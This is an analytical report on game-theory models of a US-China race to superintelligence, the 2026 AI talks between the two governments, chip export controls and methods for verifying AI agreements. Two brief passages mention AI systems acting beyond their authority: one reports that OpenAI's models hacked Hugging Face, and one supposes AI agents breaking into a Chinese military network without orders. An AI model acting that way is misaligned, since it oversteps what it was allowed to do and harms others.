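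Katzke and Futerman, who argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, value joint restraint at 10 and keep the second table's other numbers. A state should then hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will. They say their argument also works if states only mildly prefer restraint, but a state then needs much more trust in its rival. For example, a state might care only about survival, count domination as death, and see a 10% chance of losing control of any superintelligence. Its chance of survival would be 100% if both sides hold back, 90% if it races alone, 45% if it races an equal, and 0% if it holds back alone. This is still a trust dilemma, but the state should hold back only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will too.

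### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works and does not cause a disaster.

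The teams also want different things, which the model represents as enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, *n* teams with enmity *e* each choose a safety level of μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower. With full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams had half as much enmity, they would take every precaution and the chance of disaster would fall to zero.

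More surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams can see each other's capabilities. A leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety until the rival can no longer gain by cutting its own, so a near-tie leaves almost no safety. This supports Aschenbrenner's fear of a close race, but it also suggests that openness about capabilities could do harm.

The model leaves out some of the best reasons for restraint. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot respond when a rival cuts corners. Teams at full enmity also treat a disaster as no worse than losing, even though a real disaster might kill everyone.

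### RAND's models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models when two countries would choose to race. Each either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, below one half, of getting AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer harm *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war.

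Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3.

| What one country gets | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |

At a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 30, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The threshold between the two is 16, the average gain to a country from accelerating alone, given by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

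However great the harm *c*, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because it suffers *c* either way and accelerating gives it an even chance of winning. This result assumes that two countries racing are no more dangerous than one, and Abraham and colleagues accept that their conclusions could change without that assumption. In the example, a country would hold back even against a racing rival if its own acceleration added more than 16 to the harm. The increase could well be that large if war is much more likely when both countries race than when only one does.

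*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in a single round the equilibrium is for both to commit sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The only addition that helps is risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, which may give the two countries reason to cooperate on keeping dangerous AI from spreading.

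### How bad a catastrophe has to be

In these models, each country's best choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by the philosopher Edward Roussel and six co-authors, models two states that each choose to race to superintelligence or to pause for safety. It calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a pause to serve a state's own interests.

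| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: how far one state is ahead | 0 (equal rivals) |
| σ | Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | 0.1 |
| *W* | Winner's advantage: how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely | 1 (winner takes all) |
| *s* | Safety: the chance that the winner keeps control | 0.85 if it raced, 1 if it paused |
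| *C* | Cost of catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 | Varies |

A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*],

where *s* is its own safety level and *s*′ is its rival's. The first half covers a win, which may be safe or catastrophic. The second covers a rival's win, which may also be either.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% for equal rivals. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by *k* = e^((1 − 0.85)/σ). With σ at 0.1, *k* is about 4.5, so racing alone raises an equal rival's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

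The payoffs lead to two thresholds. In both, *P* is the state's own chance of winning when the two make the same choice, and *s* is 0.85. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* > *W*(1 − 1/*k*)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

It prefers to pause even though its rival is racing if

*C* > *sW*(*k* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

For equal rivals, the thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. The payoffs are for one value of *C* below both thresholds, one between them and one above both.

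| What one state gets | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

Below 1.59, both states race. Any racing risks a catastrophe, but each state accepts that risk for a better chance of winning. In the example, this is a prisoner's dilemma because both would prefer a joint pause.

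When *C* is between 1.59 and 8.86, rivals face a trust dilemma. A state pauses if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The confidence it needs falls as *C* rises, from about 79% when *C* is 2 to 48% when *C* is 3 and 13% when *C* is 6.

Above 8.86, each state pauses whatever the other does. Even if its rival races, it would rather accept an 82% chance that the rival wins than add to the danger by racing too. Unlike in the RAND model, a state here can reduce the danger by itself, because the safety of the outcome depends on who wins.

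Unequal rivals behave differently. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. It pauses whenever the laggard does, even if *C* is 0, because racing could add little to a lead that large. When *C* is below about 1.35, both race, since the laggard races whatever the leader does and the leader does not want the laggard to catch up. Between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Above 3.56, the only equilibrium is for both to pause.

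This partly supports the case for a wide American lead, because a leader that is far ahead can be careful and still stay ahead. But a careful leader might not be enough, because in the middle range the main danger comes from the country that is behind. The leader would need to give that country another reason to stop.

The thresholds also move a good deal when the other assumptions change.

| Situation | Pauses if its rival pauses, once *C* exceeds | Pauses even if its rival races, once *C* exceeds |
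|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, main example | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Equal rivals, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Equal rivals, *W* = 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Equal rivals, racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| Leader with a gap of 0.2 | Always pauses | 1.35 |
| Laggard with a gap of 0.2 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

More uncertainty makes a pause easier because cutting corners gives less of an advantage, and a smaller prize also makes it easier. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a country that built AGI would not automatically dominate the world, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power (CNAS, 2026). If so, *W* is probably below 1. Nobody knows the true risk, but 15% is a reasonable guess based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes this bad.

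### What a pause leads to

When *W* is 1, winning safely is worth 1 and living under a victorious rival is worth 0. A *C* of 1.59 therefore means that a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as far below domination as victory is above it. A government that thought domination was as bad as extinction would have a *C* of 0 and would race against an equal rival.

Katzke and Futerman imagine a government with exactly those values, yet they expect it to prefer joint restraint, because they assume that if both countries hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and both stay independent. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause makes development safe but one country still wins, so two equal rivals that both pause each face a 50% chance of being dominated.

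A treaty that kept both countries independent would therefore appeal more to a frightened government than these thresholds suggest. A short pause followed by a careful race would appeal less, and the country that expected to lose that race would still have a reason to start a preventive war.

### Adding the risk of war

Roussel and colleagues model two states that can race for total dominance but never attack each other. A few simple changes to the model, which are not in their paper, illustrate how much leaving out war could matter.

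Suppose a joint race brings a 5% chance of a war in which each side loses 1, as much as the difference between victory and domination. Each side's average loss from war is then 0.05 when both race. For equal rivals, the loss from catastrophe above which a state pauses whatever its rival does falls from 8.86 to about 7.04. The lower threshold stays at 1.59 because it applies when the rival has already paused, so there is no joint race.

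The harm from a nuclear war could easily exceed 1. If it were 5, the higher threshold would disappear, and a state that was sure its rival would race would always rather pause. But if *C* were below 1.59, it would race if it expected its rival to pause. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Fear of war would give both governments a reason to back down, but it would also tempt each to look reckless to convince the other that it would never stop.

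Fear of being attacked or dominated can also encourage racing directly. A state that pauses while its rival races may expect threats or an attack once it has fallen behind. If this adds an average loss of 0.05, the threshold rises from 8.86 to about 10.69. If a joint race adds the same loss as falling behind, the two changes cancel out exactly. The effect of war risk on the decision to race therefore depends on whether war is more likely when two countries race side by side or when one is falling behind, and Fearon's theory gives more reason to worry about the second.

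A threat of sabotage lowers the other threshold. If a state that raced alone expected to lose 0.05 to its rival's attacks, it would join a pause once *C* exceeded about 1.18, rather than 1.59. Supporters of MAIM hope for roughly this effect, but the calculation leaves out the chance that sabotage itself leads to war.

These fears do not have to be accurate. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. A believable promise not to abuse a lead, the kind *Demonstrating Restraint* studies, could calm some of these fears. In the model, such a promise lowers *W*.

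### When the rival will not wait

The most pessimistic of these models is in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan. It concerns the end of a race, when each country must decide whether to deploy its AGI before the other does. The leader gets π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, where *V* is the value of a safe AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, *D* is the loss from a catastrophe and *I* is the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the follower gets −(1 − π)*D*.

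The catastrophe term is the same whether a country leads or follows, so the country prefers to lead whenever *V* is above *I*/π, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. But deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π. Tan calls the range of *V* between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

If π is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, a country will deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5, though it should expect a loss on any prize below 37.5. If *D* doubles to 200, the threshold for deploying stays at 12.5, but the break-even prize rises to 62.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which countries deploy even though they should expect a loss.

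This gets worse when a country thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. If it puts the chance of safety at 80% for its own and 70% for its rival's, then with *D* at 100 it gains 10 just by keeping its rival from going first, enough to make deploying worthwhile even without a prize. According to Tan, several heads of AI companies have given a version of this reason for joining the race.

Sharing the benefits has the opposite effect. In the same example, if the follower were sure of 40% of the benefits, neither country would deploy until doing so benefited the two countries jointly. This is a strong argument for agreeing on how to divide the benefits before anyone wins, although a promise to share is hard to trust if the winner can no longer be punished for breaking it.

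Tan and Abraham and colleagues reach such different results mainly because they consider decisions made at different times. Abraham and colleagues study countries that can still choose not to race, while Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating. A country in the suicide region compares only going first with going second, and does not consider a world in which nobody deploys. If it believed that its rival would wait, it would have a reason to wait too. Tan's result is best read as a warning about how a trust dilemma ends once trust is gone, and it suggests that early agreement is more valuable than late agreement.

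### What the models cannot settle

Governments act on what they believe, and the models do not explain how those beliefs form. Roussel and colleagues say the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited" but think that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed that November, and a 2024 agreement to link national AI safety institutes. These show that officials took the danger seriously, but not that any government puts *C* above 1.59, and American policy since 2025 has stressed winning.

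Restraint also requires both countries to be worried. In the RAND example, suppose the United States puts the shared cost at 30 and China puts it at 10. China will accelerate whatever the United States does. If the United States knows this, it will accelerate too, because its payoff would be 30 from racing and only 14 from holding back. One government's optimism can therefore lead both to race, so a government that wants restraint has a strong reason to share its evidence of danger with its rival.

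Most of these models treat a country as a single person with fixed preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president also has to think about the next election, which may come before the benefits of restraint do. A leader might race because looking weak would lose them votes, even if the country as a whole would be safer with a pause. The opposite could happen too if voters became frightened of AI.

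Companies may not want what their governments want either. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies develop AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that set their own speed and can change it at any time, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances steadily but more slowly than AI can. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuous risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

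If the risk from racing is low, the companies race. If it is high, they slow down together, and at levels in between either can happen. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both companies race and by 5% when they keep pace with safety research. Two equal companies do better by keeping pace once the yearly risk from racing is above roughly 5%. They still might not, because each may be tempted to pull ahead. In the cooperative equilibrium, a company that gets ahead may stop and wait until either safety research or its rival catches up. An American government might find this hard to accept if the rival were Chinese.

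Restraint works in this model because each company can respond to what the other does, which countries can't do in a game they play only once. Abraham and colleagues examine repeated play in a second version of their model, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI until it does. In the earlier example with *c* at 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 6 if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, a country will stick to the baseline as long as joint restraint earns it at least 0.67 more per round from ordinary AI than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 6. Restraint therefore gets harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. Countries can strengthen it by threatening to race permanently if the other cheats, but the threat deters little if AGI is likely to arrive before they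 can carry it out.

Root found that repetition does not always help. It can make rivalry worse if an advantage gained in one round makes the next round easier to win.

The models also give conflicting results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take fewer risks when they know less about one another. Fudenberg and Koh found that companies have more trouble slowing down together if they can hide their newest AI models for a while, because one can build up a large lead before the other notices. Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide for two governments trying to keep an agreement, since they can react to what they learn. If there is no agreement, Armstrong and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about openness, because a government that discovers its rival is only just behind may decide it has no time left for safety.

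## Are the United States and China racing, and what have they agreed?

In a trust dilemma, a government that wrongly believes its rival is racing has reason to race too. So it matters whether China is trying to build superintelligence before the United States. The two countries compete to sell AI and to use it in their armed forces, but they could do both without either government trying to reach superintelligence first.

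### Competition for customers and for military advantage

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the commercial contest to a race for oil rather than for nuclear weapons. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". China wants foreign users too. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI.

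The two industries also depend on each other. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Chinese companies use American chips and that the American company Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to defend itself after OpenAI's models hacked it. Commercial rivalry alone is a weak reason for war, because a country can lose customers without fearing for its survival.

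Military competition is more dangerous, and there is good evidence of it. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists uses of AI that both armed forces want, including intelligence analysis, targeting and command. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though that is only about a seventh of what Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. Some of the most alarming claims about China came from people with a commercial interest. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

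Both governments also worry about military AI. In 2021 China published a position paper warning that it could lead to miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

### Does China want superintelligence first?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that China is not in the race that many Americans describe. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim is about China's aims, and he doesn't deny that superintelligence could be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI might plausibly reach a point where the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely.

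Much of the evidence appears in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of his co-authors. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but it doesn't commit the country to any particular approach. China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a large state project to build AGI would require.

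Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. But some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think AGI will need to interact with the physical world.

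Official plans are limited evidence, because a government would leave a secret project out of them. They also predate the rapid AI progress of the second half of 2026. The lack of centralised computing is better evidence, since moving so many chips would be hard to hide. Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that China had not begun a state-led race by early 2026. That is less reassuring about what China might do next, particularly as its companies already have the goal and much of the expertise.

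American AI companies have had reasons to exaggerate the race with China. According to Transformer, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officers in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the 2025 AI action plan mention China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government support. The companies' warnings may still be true, but they need backing from people who don't profit from them.

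The contest that looks most like a race to superintelligence is between American companies, and even they have some choice about how fast they go. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

### How far behind China is

The estimates given earlier put the best Chinese models six or seven months behind the best American ones. The true gap may be wider, because American companies have stronger models they have not released. The gap in chips is much larger. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's efforts to build its own chips are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies make up part of the difference by renting computing power abroad and using what they have more efficiently.

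Chinese AI companies also seem to spend far less than American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison leaves out large Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which can pay for AI out of their profits. But it fits the view of Kyle Chan, a China researcher at the Brookings Institution. He thinks American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to create AGI, while Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robotics.

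A country can stay a few months behind by following others, which takes fewer resources than leading, so a small gap does not prove that China is racing. But American officials may find it hard to tell a follower from a determined rival.

### How a false belief could start a race

In the trust dilemma from the previous section, a small loss of trust could start a race. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If American leaders put the chance at 60%, holding back is worth 1.8 to them and racing 1.6. If alarming reports cut their estimate to 40%, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so they race. China sees this and lowers its own estimate of American restraint. If China then races too, the reports will seem to have been right.

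Some evidence supports the second step. The 2025 AI action plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, came out during a major AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

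Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but it still went on to build about a thousand new missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force enormously. The false alarm was only one cause of the two buildups.

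If the United States instead wrongly assumed that China wasn't racing, it could fall behind before it noticed. American officials therefore need good evidence about whether China is racing.

### What chip sales say about American aims

A government that believed it was in a race for world domination would be unlikely to sell its rival better equipment. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly out of concern that the first country with AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The Trump administration later allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. The sales make more sense as commercial policy. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to build its own.

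In November 2026 the US government tightened the rules again by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres, including those outside China, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres abroad had let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips without importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster dates the rule from 19 November, the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to The Washington Sun, Congress was considering stricter controls in early December.

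China's behaviour is also mixed. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. A country in a desperate hurry would probably have bought as many as it could, while one preparing for a long rivalry might accept slower progress in return for independence. But Xi made looser chip controls one of his main requests in Washington in September, so China is still interested in American chips.

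On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. It would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad, but people overseas could still use them through websites and apps. Rendall and colleagues doubt that there is a race partly because they see much less secrecy and control in AI than in the nuclear arms race. The Chinese draft is a small step toward such secrecy and control, but it exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, an exemption no government would make for the design of a decisive weapon.

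### Do the controls buy safety?

Supporters of chip controls hope to slow China down and use the extra time to make AI safer. There is some evidence that the controls could slow China down. The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. But the extra time helps safety only if American companies use it for that, and the controls do not require them to.

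Critics think the controls push China to catch up. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators largely agree that further restrictions would only speed up the country's drive for self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect" in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

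The controls could slow China now and strengthen it later. Suppose they hold Chinese AI back by a year but also cause China to make competitive chips in 2032 rather than 2036. If superintelligence arrives in 2029, the controls will have widened the American lead at the critical time. If it arrives in 2034, the United States will already have lost its main source of leverage.

A wider lead is not necessarily good for peace, because a country that is falling behind has more reason to consider preventive war. On that view, chip controls might be most useful as something to trade. Xi wants them loosened, and the United States could ask for limits on the most dangerous AI in return. Nothing made public so far suggests the two governments have discussed such a deal.

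### The talks up to September 2026

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account of their meeting. The agreement covers the final decision to launch, but not AI systems that warn of an attack or advise the people who decide.

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. The two governments afterwards described their aim as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026), the White House reported agreement on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not confirm, which is a reason for caution about any understanding that only one side describes.

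Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned talks only as the first under Trump.

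In public, the two leaders sounded further apart. Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood beside him at the White House and called for AI to remain under human control.

The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments made two commitments in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes almost identical American and Chinese statements that set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American statement uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI", so the wording does not commit either country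 to discuss superintelligence in particular.

China's foreign ministry also said that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as a one-page document with little detail.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue by the end of November. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent had announced the dialogue's launch. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen eight days later.

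Bessent made the most important claim about that meeting when he told CNBC on 20 November that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone that jams a radar on its own, which is how a flash war might begin, but the second might not.

According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This is consistent with what Bessent said, but much less specific. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the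 understanding would work.

| Date | Commitment | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Published wording | Limits on AI that warns or advises leaders |
| September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue | Matching statements from both governments | Any duty to reach an agreement |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Matching statements from both governments | A definition of an incident |
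| September 2026 | A memorandum on military crisis communications | China's statement | A published text |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's account, with more general Chinese wording | A written agreement and an explanation of how it would work |

None of these commitments limits how capable either country's AI can become. Lonergan adds that the September measures have no means of enforcement or verification and leave the balance of AI power unchanged. She considers them confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding) rather than arms control.

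### How much the risk of war has fallen

The incident channel could help most with accidents. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese military network, as in the earlier example, American officials could use the channel to send China technical evidence that nobody had ordered the attack.

But a channel works only if someone answers, and the record is not encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Even if officials do talk, a claim that a cyberattack was an accident is hard to trust, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. Regular meetings in calmer times could help each side judge when to believe the other, so the dialogue is worth having even if it produces no agreements.

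The promises about human control address a different danger, that automated forces could start or widen a fight. They would be useful if both militaries changed their procedures to match, but there is no public evidence that either has done so because of the Shenzhen meeting. Human approval may also add little protection if the person has only 30 seconds to decide on an AI system's recommendation.

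The talks have probably reduced the risk of accidental war slightly, but they have done almost nothing to reduce the risk of preventive war. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would want to know how close the rival was to building it and whether the rival would stop. Dialogue might eventually lead to assurances on both points, but neither country has offered them, so the commitment problem remains.

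Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could make the existing promises more useful by publishing the Shenzhen understanding in English and Chinese and saying which military actions it covers. They could also agree on what counts as an AI incident and how soon each side must report one. None of this would require either country to slow its AI development or let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

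## Could an agreement be verified and enforced?

Trump and Xi have not agreed on any way for either country to check on the other. That matters little for a promise to hold talks, but it would matter a great deal for a limit on AI itself, because a country that kept to the limit while its rival cheated could end up at the rival's mercy. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

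Verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement comply, can partly replace trust. In the earlier trust dilemma, the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose American officials put the chance at 40%, but inspectors would catch a cheat 80% of the time and never accuse a country that complied. If the inspectors find nothing, the officials should raise their estimate to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 77%. That is above 50%, so a government that would have raced now has a reason to hold back.

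### What inspectors would look for

Training advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than ideas or data. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police trace existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports and electricity use. Surprise inspections and whistleblowers would help find the rest. New chips would be easier to track, because only a few companies can make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to tell whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one.

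| What to check | How | What inspectors might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, a register of owners, inspections | Smuggled chips, or chips sold before the register began |
| Data centres | Satellite images, heat, electricity use | Small sites, or sites inside military bases |
| Training runs | Company logs, network monitors, features built into chips | One large run split among many sites |
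| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers, records of where key staff work | Ideas, which leave almost no physical trace |
| Deployment | Tests of public products, records of chip use | AI that a company or an army uses only internally |

A government can use some verification methods without a rival's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists satellites, energy monitoring and whistleblowers among them. Others require access to the rival's facilities or an agreement about hardware.

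Combining detection methods makes a secret project much harder to hide. If three independent methods each have a 60% chance of detecting a project within a year, the chance that all three miss it is about 6%. Real methods are less independent, since a government that hides a building from satellites will probably also watch its staff closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 mechanisms and warns that a system is only as strong as its weakest part. For example, a perfect count of declared chips would achieve little if nobody could find the undeclared ones.

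### Checking a computation without reading it

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre without learning what they are doing. Checking that the chips aren't training a forbidden model is harder, because the owner wants to keep the code and data secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check this while keeping the code and data secret.

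Suppose the United States wants to check a Chinese data centre. While the chips run, trusted hardware produces a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of code and data. The string reveals nothing about the contents, but if China later substituted different contents, they would not match it. China then sends the encrypted code and data to a neutral data centre that the two countries have built and guard together. Computers there check that everything matches the commitments, run tests that the United States has supplied, and release only the result, which shows whether China followed the rules without revealing its secrets.

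The trusted hardware could be part of the AI chip. Some leading chips already have suitable features, known as confidential computing, though Harack and colleagues want more research on whether these could withstand a very sophisticated cyberattack. Adding new features would take several years, because companies would have to design new chips and make enough to replace the old ones. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China might suspect that Nvidia had hidden something inside.

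Alternatively, the hardware could sit in the network that connects the chips. Engineers could use older, simpler components there, which both countries could inspect or make together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to develop, but the cost and difficulty of installing them everywhere are still unknown.

In July 2025 they judged that countries could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project, but not rules about what data centres compute. They thought such rules could be verified after five years of serious effort, or perhaps sooner. They expected only limited progress on verifying rules about AI weapons, because armies will not let rivals study them closely. For these estimates, they deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which algorithms improve quickly and developers can spread training over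 many small sites.

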